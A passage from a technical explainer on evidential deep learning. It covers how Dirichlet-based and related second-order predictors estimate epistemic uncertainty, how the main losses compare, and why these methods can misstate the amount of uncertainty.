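# Evidential deep learning and other second-order predictors as estimates of epistemic uncertainty

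## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what a second-order prediction is

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training a neural network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. An ordinary classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to a list of probabilities, one for each class. An evidential network instead outputs the parameters of a distribution over such lists. It does this in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and is trained by minimising a loss, like any other network. Its designers interpret a wider distribution as greater epistemic uncertainty. Related methods output a set of distributions and treat its size as a measure of this uncertainty.

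Engineers want such numbers for medicine, driving and robotics. The most demanding use is a safety certificate, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system stays out of unsafe states with at least a given probability. Some of these proofs rely on a learned dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action taken. In those proofs, the reported uncertainty must bound the model's error. Whether it can do so depends on a few distinctions, which a coin can illustrate.

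### A forecast of one half

Two people forecast the next toss of a coin, and both give heads a probability of 1/2. One has tossed this coin ten thousand times and seen heads in half of the tosses. The other has never handled it and would not be surprised to learn that it is badly bent. A listener cannot tell the two forecasters apart from their forecasts alone. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that the standard Bayesian calculation hides this difference by construction. It averages over all the biases the coin might have, and the average is 1/2 whether the forecaster is certain the coin is fair or considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

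The first forecaster has only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data does not remove it. The second also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of uncertainty without randomness. A person who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they would be about a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. The two terms are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to a contrast between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief.

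The distinction makes no difference to a single bet at even odds, as Bayesians often point out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that the source of the uncertainty matters because a decision-maker can often refuse to decide, wait, or collect the data that would help most. The source also matters when events repeat. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/11, because the same bias affects all ten tosses. Similarly, a controller that consults a learned dynamics model uses the same model at every step, so a single mistake in the model can recur along the whole path.

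Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) sort predictions into levels. A level-0 prediction names an outcome, such as "heads". A level-1, or first-order, prediction gives a single probability distribution over outcomes. A level-2, or second-order, prediction gives a probability distribution over first-order predictions. Suppose two forecasters, one experienced with a coin and one not, both give heads a probability of 1/2. They agree at level 1, but at level 2 the experienced forecaster puts nearly all belief close to 1/2, while the other spreads belief over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

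A credal set is another way to express the same ignorance. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions that the forecaster considers plausible, where "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. For a coin, it is an interval of probabilities of heads, such as 0.3 to 0.7, and the interval from 0 to 1 represents total ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think sets express ignorance more naturally than distributions do. A forecaster can add a candidate to a set without changing the others, but the probabilities in a distribution must sum to one, so raising one requires lowering another.

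They also point to a difficulty with the uniform distribution, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. For example, if a cube's side is between 1 and 2 metres, a uniform distribution over the side gives a probability of about 65% that the volume is in the lower half of its range, from 1 to 4.5 cubic metres, although nobody has learned anything about the volume. The interval from 1 to 2 metres alone implies only that the volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres. However, a set does not indicate which of its members deserve more belief.

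The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature of each object but separate when it sees two. Adding the second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty caused by the overlap, but the learner then needs more data to fit its model. A die roll looks random only to someone who does not track the die's motion. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that some randomness does not depend on the model in this way, since in standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay stays random however rich the model. In a robot's dynamics model, "irreducible" noise may come from an unmeasured variable, such as the wetness of the ground.

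### The Dirichlet distribution and the ten tosses

Most evidential classifiers express their second-order prediction as a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. For K classes it has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at the probability vector (θ₁, …, θ_K) is proportional to the product of the terms θ_k^(α_k − 1). With two classes statisticians call it a Beta distribution. Write α₀ for the sum of the parameters. Two formulas do most of the work:

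- the mean of θ_k is α_k / α₀;
- the variance of θ_k is α_k(α₀ − α_k) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1)).

The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the average first-order prediction, and if the ratios stay the same, a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. When every parameter equals 1, the distribution is uniform over all probability vectors.

Dirichlet distributions are convenient because updating them on data only requires counting. If a forecaster starts with parameters α₁, …, α_K and then observes class k a total of c_k times, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_k + c_k. Researchers therefore often interpret the parameters as evidence, or pseudo-counts, meaning the number of imagined observations of each class.

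The uniform prior over a coin's bias, Beta(1, 1), has a standard deviation of 0.289. After ten tosses with five heads, it becomes Beta(6, 6), which has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.139, so a bias of 0.3 or 0.7 is still quite possible. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, the distribution is Beta(5001, 5001), with the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.005. A thousand times as much data narrows the distribution by a factor of about 28, roughly the square root of a thousand. Any method that claims to quantify epistemic uncertainty should reproduce this shrinkage here, since this is one of the easiest problems it could be given.

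Even here the prior affects the answer. Haußmann and colleagues work through a similar coin example with the prior Beta(2, 2), and after one toss their posterior is still close to that prior. With five heads in ten tosses, their prior gives a standard deviation of 0.129 instead of 0.139; after 10,000 tosses the two priors give practically identical answers. The calculation also assumes that the tosses are independent and the bias is constant. If someone swaps the coin halfway through, the narrow posterior is wrong, and nothing in the formula reveals the error.

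A network faces a harder problem than the coin-tosser because, as Bengs and colleagues observe, a coin supplies many outcomes for one unknown probability, while a learner usually sees at most one label for any particular input. The network has to use evidence from similar inputs, assuming that the class probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. An evidential network outputs parameters α_k(x), which are not actual counts but estimates of how many observations the training data are worth at input x.

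Too little data is only one source of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues list three more: randomness in training, such as the random starting weights; a model family that does not contain the true relationship between inputs and outputs; and inputs from conditions the training data did not cover. More data from the original conditions does not reduce the uncertainty from the last two.

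### Scores of epistemic uncertainty

A second-order distribution is an unwieldy object, and most applications boil it down to one number. Three such scores are common.

Vacuity is the number of classes divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, K / α₀. It equals 1 for the uniform distribution and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential methods, gives the denominator as Σ(α_k + 1). The result is the same if α_k counts only the observed evidence, without the starting count of one per class.

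Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual first-order predictions. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is 0 when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The first term measures total uncertainty and the second measures its aleatoric part, so the difference is the information that the next label would carry about the unknown probabilities. It has a closed form for a Dirichlet distribution. Ulmer and colleagues put this score under a third heading, "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from inputs unlike the training data. Training on data like those inputs would reduce this uncertainty too, so it is epistemic in the sense given above.

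By the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome equals the average variance within each first-order prediction plus the variance of their means. The second term, the variance of the predicted mean, is the epistemic part. For a coin scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the total variance is 0.25 in all three states of knowledge below, and only the split between the two terms changes.

| Data seen | Second-order distribution | Standard deviation | Vacuity | Mutual information (natural log) | Variance of the predicted mean |
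|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| 5 heads in 10 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |

The scores rank these rows in the same order, but they measure different things. Vacuity does not depend on the mean. For example, Beta(6, 6) and Beta(1, 11) have the same vacuity, though the second has less than a third of the variance of the first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the uniform distribution does not maximise variance. A forecaster who is sure that the coin has two heads or two tails, but cannot say which, has a variance of 0.25, three times that of a forecaster who knows nothing. The entropy of the second-order distribution is not a full measure either, because it does not depend on where the belief lies. A distribution over the middle half of the interval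 and one over the two outer quarters can have the same entropy.

### Comparing distributions, scoring forecasts, covering outcomes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. It also depends on direction. The divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads three times in four is 0.144, while the reverse is 0.131. Many evidential losses contain a KL term that pulls the predicted Dirichlet distribution towards the uniform one. The divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.56 for Beta(6, 6) and about 3.9 for Beta(5001, 5001), so such a term penalizes the network more when it predicts more evidence.

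A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two common examples are the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and code heads as 1 and tails as 0. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The expected log loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, and infinite for a forecast of 1. Loss minimisation therefore works at first order, because with enough data the network that minimises the loss is the one with the right probabilities.

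The argument needs outcomes drawn from the distribution the learner is trying to predict, and at second order there are none. The coin has one bias, and nobody can draw a sample of biases from the forecaster's state of knowledge. Bengs and colleagues describe level 2 as having no ground truth, unlike levels 0 and 1. Jessica, in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that if a first-order forecast is calibrated, so that events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, then someone who acts on the forecast alone can do no better than treat it as the truth. But she notes that even such a forecast gives no summary of how much the forecaster knows.

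Split conformal calibration instead guarantees a minimum probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. The user sets aside labelled examples not used in training and computes an error score for each, such as the distance between prediction and outcome. For 90% coverage with 99 examples, the user takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. The prediction set for a new input contains every outcome whose score does not exceed that threshold. If the new example and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 90%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network, but it is an average over inputs, and coverage can fall well below 90% for a particular kind of input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty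 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that exchangeability fails when test inputs come from a different source than the calibration set.

### Why a single pass became attractive

Older methods obtain a second-order prediction by running many networks, or one network many times. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Each plausible setting of the weights gives its own first-order prediction, and the spread of these predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of realistic size, so practitioners sample from an approximation. Monte Carlo dropout does this with little compute by running one network several times and switching off a random fraction of its units each time. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as epistemic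 uncertainty.

In the comparison by Gillis and Trappenberg, an ensemble of M networks (commonly five) takes M times as much training and M times as much computation per prediction as a single network. Dropout needs only one training run but still many passes per prediction. An evidential network needs one training run and one pass per prediction. For a robot that must predict many times a second on a small computer, that difference may determine which method is usable.

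The methods that require more computation are not fully reliable either. Gillis and Trappenberg report that common approximations to Bayesian networks, such as dropout, explore only one neighbourhood of good weight settings and so tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles do better on most benchmarks, and the survey calls them the de facto gold standard, but their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Even when the networks in an ensemble agree, they may all be making the same error.

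Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the appeal of the alternative with measurements of iris flowers, comparing an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout passes and one evidential network on three test points. At a point far from all the training data, the ensemble and the dropout model still put more probability on two of the three species, while the evidential network returned an almost uniform Dirichlet distribution. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three points on a toy data set. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that ordinary training does not push a Dirichlet network towards this ideal behaviour, which is why so much of the literature is about new losses and extra training data.

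A single evidential network has one fixed setting of its weights, so the spread it reports cannot come from differences between the predictions of plausible weight settings. The spread is a learned output like any other, so its meaning depends on what training rewarded.

### Ranking inputs and stating an amount

People use uncertainty scores for two jobs. In one, the score only has to rank inputs. For example, a hospital might send the scans with the most uncertain predictions to a radiologist, or an active-learning system might request labels for the inputs where labels are expected to help most. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which separates inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, is also a ranking task. Researchers usually evaluate it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution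 one.

At other times the score has to give an amount. For example, "The probability of heads lies between 0.22 and 0.78" is a claim about the coin that can be false. Bengs and colleagues call a second-order prediction faithful when it expresses the learner's epistemic uncertainty appropriately. In the strict sense needed for a proof, this means that the amount of uncertainty reported matches the amount the data leave unknown.

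A network can rank inputs perfectly by epistemic uncertainty and still badly misstate how large that uncertainty is. If it multiplies every Dirichlet parameter by 100 on every input, the means do not change, so its accuracy, Brier score and log loss stay the same. Every vacuity falls by the same factor, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC also stay the same. But where the data justify Beta(6, 6), the network now gives Beta(600, 600), with a standard deviation of 0.014. The range within two standard deviations of the mean shrinks from 0.22–0.78 to 0.47–0.53. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives exactly five heads in ten tosses about one time in ten, yet Beta(600, 600) all but rules that coin out. Gillis and Trappenberg list difficulty in calibrating the scale of the evidence among the known weaknesses of evidential networks.

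Conformal calibration partly fixes this, since it converts any score, however badly scaled, into prediction sets with known average coverage. But that coverage is for the next outcome. For the coin, a set with 90% coverage would be "heads or tails" for both forecasters, so the sets would again not show the difference between them.

A safety proof does the second job, using a bound on the dynamics model's error to calculate how far the real system could stray from the predicted path. If the bound is too wide, the proof may fail to certify a safe system. A bound that is too narrow is worse, because the certificate is then false even if the states are ranked correctly from most to least uncertain.

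## How evidential classifiers are built and trained

An evidential classifier differs from an ordinary one in its loss and in its last step, which turns the network's raw outputs into Dirichlet parameters. A training set contains no correct Dirichlet distributions to learn from, so designers must add a rule for how much evidence the network should output. The main designs differ mostly in that rule.

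### From raw outputs to Dirichlet parameters

An ordinary classifier computes features, a list of numbers that summarise the input. Its last layer combines them into a score z_k for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities. This division discards the overall size of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

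The simplest evidential network skips the division in softmax and uses the exponentiated logits as Dirichlet parameters, α_k = exp(z_k). Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that the mean of the resulting distribution is the softmax output. With three classes, logits of 1.39, 0 and 0 give the parameters (4, 1, 1) and the mean (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). Adding 2.30 to each logit gives (40, 10, 10). The mean is the same, but the standard deviation of the first probability falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The usual log loss depends only on the mean, so it is the same for both. An evidential network therefore needs a loss that also depends on the sum of the parameters.

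Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, use a different last step. They replace negative outputs with zero, treat the result as the evidence e_k for each class, and add one to get α_k = e_k + 1. Outputs of 3, −1 and 0 again give (4, 1, 1). *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) also adds one, but first applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of replacing negative outputs with zero. With either version, no parameter can fall below 1, and the Dirichlet distribution is uniform when there is no evidence for any class. Exponentials can give parameters below 1, and the distribution then concentrates near the corners, where one class has almost all the probability.

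Sensoy and colleagues interpret the parameters using subjective logic, a formalism that divides one unit of belief among the classes and assigns the remainder to "I do not know". The belief in class k is e_k/α₀, and the remainder is the vacuity, K/α₀. In their ten-class example, a belief of 0.8 in the first class and a vacuity of 0.2 correspond to α₀ = 50, so the first class has 40 units of evidence and the parameters are (41, 1, …, 1). Subjective logic provides a way to interpret the evidence, but the network has to learn how much evidence to output during training.

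### Prior networks and their hand-set targets

Malinin and Gales specify the amount of evidence directly, by training the network to produce one of three Dirichlet shapes. For an input that clearly belongs to one class, the distribution should be narrow and close to that class's corner. Where classes overlap, it should be narrow and central, which represents high confidence that the outcome is close to random. For an input unlike the training data, it should be flat. They call a network trained this way a prior network.

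Training uses a set of ordinary labelled examples and a set of OOD inputs. The target is a narrow Dirichlet distribution near the corner of the labelled class for each labelled example, and the uniform distribution for each OOD input. The loss is the sum of the average KL divergences between target and prediction on the two sets.

The trainer chooses how narrow the first kind of target is. In the 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales fix the sum of the target's parameters and set its mean to put nearly all the probability on the labelled class, with a small share ε on each other class. Without ε, the target would have all its probability in one corner of the simplex, which makes the loss hard to minimise. They also suggest adding the ordinary log loss on the labelled data.

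The second data set is harder to justify, because nobody has a sample of every input the network might receive. Malinin and Gales list two substitutes: artificial points that a generative model places at the edge of the training data, and a different real data set. The network then learns to give high uncertainty for those inputs, but may or may not do so for others. In a later experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with another photograph collection as the OOD set. The network could barely distinguish CIFAR-100 from the similar CIFAR-10.

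The loss itself also had a fault, which *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified and fixed. The paper writes the target more simply, as β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where β is, for instance, 100 for ordinary examples, and is 0 for OOD examples. If two classes are equally common at some input, half of the labels there give the target Beta(101, 1) and the other half give Beta(1, 101). The right answer is a narrow distribution around 1/2.

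The 2018 loss measures the divergence from the target to the prediction. Averaged over the labels, it fits a single Beta distribution to a mixture with a peak at each end. The divergence is very large if the prediction gives almost no probability to a region where the target has a lot, so the prediction has to cover both peaks. The best fit is approximately Beta(0.21, 0.21), a U-shaped distribution with a mutual information of 0.46, compared with only 0.19 for the uniform distribution, which is the target for OOD inputs. The network would therefore assign more epistemic uncertainty to a familiar but ambiguous input than to an unfamiliar one. Malinin and Gales saw this reversal in a simulation with three overlapping classes, where mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data.

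They fix this by measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the prediction to the target. Averaging the loss over labels then averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves. Since the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising constant, the combined target is a single Dirichlet distribution with the averaged parameters. In the example this is Beta(51, 51), centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The change also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the reverse divergence misclassified 7.5% of test images, compared with 14.7% for the original divergence and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

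The reverse divergence puts the distribution in the right place, but β still sets its width. With β = 1,000, the same input would have the target Beta(501, 501), with a standard deviation of 0.016, and nothing in the labels favours either value of β. Malinin and Gales state that β is set by hand, and they use this freedom to detect adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. For those images they keep the correct class but set β = 1, so that the network learns to give the right answer with a wide distribution.

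### Sensoy's squared loss and its penalty

Sensoy and colleagues need no OOD examples. They start from a familiar loss for a single probability vector and extend it to a whole Dirichlet distribution. They consider three versions, where y is the true class and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values:

- the log loss of the mean prediction, log α₀ − log α_y;
- the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y);
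- the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) call the loss an inner loss if the averaging happens before the loss is applied, as in the first version, and an outer loss if it happens afterwards. An inner loss without a penalty depends only on the mean. When the first class is correct, the log loss of the mean is therefore 0.405 for both (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10). The averaged log loss also depends on the sum of the parameters, and falls from 0.450 to 0.410. Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the two logarithmic versions produced excessive evidence and less stable results in their trials.

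The averaged squared error splits into two parts:

Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(α₀ + 1),

where p_k = α_k/α₀ is the mean probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first part is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution.

With parameters (4, 1, 1) and the first class true, the mean is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), so the squared error is 1/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 0.167. The products p_k(1 − p_k) add up to 0.5, and α₀ + 1 is 7, so the variance is 0.071 and the loss is 0.238. With (40, 10, 10), the mean and the error are the same, but the variance is 0.5/61 = 0.008, and the loss falls to 0.175. The network has lowered its loss by outputting a Dirichlet sum ten times as large, although it has seen no more data.

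Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error part of this loss is always larger than the variance part for each class, and that the error part falls when the network adds evidence for the true class. They conclude that the loss encourages more evidence only when that evidence improves the fit to the data. The example contradicts this conclusion, because the loss falls even though the fit is unchanged.

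To resist this, they add a penalty, the KL divergence of a Dirichlet distribution from the uniform one. Before computing it, Sensoy and colleagues reset the true class's parameter to 1, so that only evidence for the wrong classes is penalized. If the first class is the true one, the penalty for (40, 10, 10) is the divergence of (1, 10, 10) from (1, 1, 1). The penalty for (40, 1, 1) is zero, because the reset turns it into (1, 1, 1), which is the uniform distribution.

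Later analyses often simplify this step. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) defines the penalty over the whole predicted distribution, including the true class's evidence. Jürgens and colleagues list it simply as an entropy term in their overview. The table compares the two forms, each with a weight of 1 and the first class as the true class.

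| Parameters | Squared loss | Sensoy's penalty | Total | Penalty on the whole Dirichlet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.238 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.953 | 1.191 |
| (40, 10, 10) | 0.175 | 2.201 | 2.376 | 2.612 | 2.787 |
| (40, 1, 1) | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 | 4.783 | 4.789 |

Both penalties give (40, 10, 10) a higher total loss than (4, 1, 1), as intended. But (40, 1, 1) has the lowest total under the original penalty and the highest under the simplified one. With the original penalty, the loss for a single label keeps falling as the true class's evidence increases, so no finite amount minimizes it.

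The original penalty can still limit that evidence indirectly. If a similar input is labeled as the second class, evidence for the first class counts as misleading for that input, and the parameters (40, 1, 1) incur the full penalty of 4.783. The limit therefore comes from disagreement among the labels of similar inputs. Where the labels all agree, the loss sets no limit, however many such inputs the training set contains. In practice, the evidence stays finite because training stops after a finite time.

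Sensoy and colleagues raise the penalty's weight in equal steps to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). If the penalty were at full strength from the start, it could push the network towards the uniform distribution on examples that it would later have learned to classify.

### Belief matching

Belief matching replaces the squared error with the averaged log loss and applies the penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution. Shen and colleagues trace it to work by Chen and colleagues in 2018 and by Joo, Chung and Seo in 2020, who justified it as a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior. For a predicted distribution q over probability vectors π and a prior distribution p, the loss for an example with label y is

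E_q[−log π_y] + λ KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over q, and λ is a positive weight chosen by the trainer.

Rearranging this loss shows how much evidence it favours. With ν = 1/λ, the two terms combine into λ times the average, under q, of log q(π) − log[p(π) π_y^ν]. Apart from a constant, this is λ times the KL divergence of q from the distribution proportional to p(π) π_y^ν. That distribution is the Bayesian posterior after starting from the prior p and making ν observations of class y. With a uniform prior, it is the Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 + ν for the labelled class and 1 for every other class.

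Each training label therefore counts as ν observations. If there are three classes and the label is the first, λ = 1 counts the label once and makes the target (2, 1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the label counts a hundred times and the target is (101, 1, 1), which is the prior network's target with β = 100. Shen and colleagues use λ = 0.0001 by default in their experiments, so each label counts ten thousand times.

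Because the loss averages over examples, more data does not narrow the target distribution the way more tosses narrowed the distribution in the previous section's coin example. With ν = 10,000, the averaged target is Beta(5001, 5001) for both five heads in ten tosses and 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

### Posterior networks

The losses of Sensoy and colleagues and of belief matching are computed only on training data, so they do not constrain the network's outputs on inputs unlike that data. A network that outputs Dirichlet parameters directly can give any values for such inputs, including very large ones. Shen and colleagues credit Charpentier and colleagues with raising this problem in 2020. Charpentier and colleagues addressed it with the posterior network, which computes evidence differently.

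A posterior network first maps an input x to a short list of features, f(x). For each class it also learns a probability density over these features, using a normalizing flow. This is a model that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through a series of reversible steps, so that the density at any point remains easy to compute. The parameters are then

α_k(x) = 1 + N_k · density of class k at f(x),

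where N_k is the number of training examples of class k. The formula imitates the Bayesian update by counting, with a prior of one per class.

Suppose the training set has 500, 300 and 200 examples of three classes, and at some input the class densities are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.0005. Multiplying each count by its density gives evidence of 10, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters (11, 1.3, 1.1), and the vacuity is 0.22. At another input where the densities are a thousand times lower, nearly all the evidence disappears and the vacuity rises to 0.997. A density must integrate to 1, so it cannot be high everywhere. The method relies on this to keep evidence low away from the data, without an OOD training set.

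The method works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. If f maps a strange photograph to the same place as a familiar one, the density there is high and the network outputs plenty of evidence. In practice, the method also may not rank inputs usefully. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that both posterior networks and Sensoy's method did worse than an ordinary single network at choosing which photographs to leave unclassified.

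Because the formula contains the number of training examples, its output looks more like a real count than the output of the other designs, but it still depends on the scale of the learned features. A density is an amount per unit of volume, and here the volume is measured in the feature space the network learns. With six features, the number Shen and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, doubling every feature divides the density, and therefore the evidence, by 64, although the data are the same. The loss influences which scale the network learns, so the evidence still depends on the loss.

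For that loss, Charpentier and colleagues use the averaged log loss minus λ times the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet distribution. Subtracting entropy favours wider distributions and has the same effect as penalising divergence from the uniform distribution, because for a fixed number of classes that divergence equals the negative entropy plus a constant. This is therefore the same loss as in belief matching with a uniform prior, with a different name and justification.

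In 2022 Charpentier and colleagues introduced the natural posterior network, which learns a single density for all the classes. This density determines the total evidence, and a separate output divides the total among the classes. The same construction works for counts and continuous outcomes, with another distribution in place of the Dirichlet.

### One objective behind most of the losses

Shen and colleagues show that most of these losses do the same thing. Each one assigns a fixed target distribution to every label and trains the network to bring its prediction close to the target for the observed label. Their Theorem 4.1 states this as a single objective:

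average of D(target for y, prediction at x) over the training data + γ × average of D(prior, prediction at x) over OOD data.

D is either the forward or the reverse KL divergence, and γ is zero for methods without OOD data. The target is the prior, updated as though the label had been observed ν times. The table gives their classification of the methods, all with a uniform prior.

| Method | Target for label y | Direction of the divergence | OOD data | How the network computes its parameters |
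|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, 2018 | 1 + ν for y, 1 for the others | target to prediction | yes | direct output |
| Prior network, 2019 | 1 + ν for y, 1 for the others | prediction to target | yes | direct output |
| Squared loss, penalty on the whole Dirichlet | not a Dirichlet distribution | prediction to target | no | direct output |
| Belief matching | 1 + ν for y, 1 for the others | prediction to target | no | direct output |
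| Posterior network | 1 + ν for y, 1 for the others | prediction to target | no | one density per class |
| Natural posterior network | 1 + ν for y, 1 for the others | prediction to target | no | one density for all classes |

The last two entries in the final column follow the appendix of Shen and colleagues, which describes the networks in detail. Their summary table swaps these two entries by mistake.

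Malinin and Gales had already shown part of this equivalence in an appendix to their 2019 paper. Their loss on labelled data equals β times the averaged log loss, minus the entropy of the prediction, so dividing by β gives the posterior network's loss with λ = 1/β. They also observe that the averaged log loss is approximately the ordinary log loss plus (1 − p_y)/(2α_y). Like the variance term in Sensoy's loss, this extra term favours more evidence even when the mean is unchanged, because it shrinks as the true class's parameter α_y grows. The entropy term has to counteract it.

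Two networks with the same objective may still behave differently. By the theorem, the losses have the same minimum when the networks can represent the same functions. But a posterior network and a belief-matching network compute their parameters differently, so they can give very different outputs on inputs far from the training data, where neither loss has examples to fit. Near the data, both are trained toward a target whose width the trainer chose through ν. The target for a label does not depend on the size of the training set, and the mathematical results on these losses use this fact.

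The theorem exactly covers belief matching, the losses of both posterior networks, and the 2019 prior network. For the 2018 prior network, it covers the version with targets of 1 + ν and 1. The smoothed targets in the original paper have this form only if the share ε equals one divided by the chosen sum of the parameters. Other values of ε also give each label a fixed target, but a slightly different one. The objective does not include the optional extra log loss.

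For the squared loss, the theorem covers only the simplified version, which applies the penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution. The target density for this version is proportional to exp(−‖π − y‖²/λ), where y is the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. No Dirichlet distribution has this form, so the network can only approximate it. Sensoy's original loss does not fit the scheme. With a fixed target density for each label, the divergence from the target would grow without limit as the prediction narrowed to a single point. The original loss approaches zero as the prediction narrows in this way, for example with Dirichlet parameters (40, 1, 1), (400, 1, 1), (4000, 1, 1) and so on. A proof about the simplified loss therefore does not apply to the 2018 method without a separate argument.

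The theorem also does not cover inner losses, such as the log loss of the mean. Shen and colleagues name another exception, Fisher-EDL, a 2023 variant of the squared loss by Deng and colleagues. It weights errors by a quantity that depends on the network's predicted parameters, so the target changes with the prediction and the proof no longer applies. Shen and colleagues separately treat methods that train one network to imitate many, because the targets in these methods come from disagreement among the imitated networks instead of from a single label.

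## Evidential regression, and why its likelihood cannot separate the two uncertainties

A robot's dynamics model has to predict numbers, such as the position of an arm a tenth of a second from now, which is a regression task. The best-known evidential method for regression is *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019). It uses an inner loss, which scores only the averaged prediction. For a Dirichlet distribution, such a loss ignores the amount of evidence. The regression loss has a similar fault, but it is harder to notice because changing any single output of the network does change the loss.

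### Four outputs and two variances

A regression network that also estimates noise usually outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian. Amini and colleagues instead have the network describe a distribution over these two numbers, the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. To sample from it, one draws σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and then draws μ from a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν. The network outputs γ, ν, α and β, with ν and β positive and α above 1. These give:

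- the prediction, γ;
- the aleatoric variance, which is the expected noise variance β/(α − 1);
- the epistemic variance, which is the variance of μ, or β/(ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is therefore the aleatoric variance divided by ν. This makes sense if ν counts measurements. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, show from the Bayesian update that m measurements of the same quantity add m to both ν and 2α. If the noise variance is 9 and the prior carries almost no information, 100 measurements reduce the epistemic variance to about 0.09, and 10,000 reduce it to about 0.0009.

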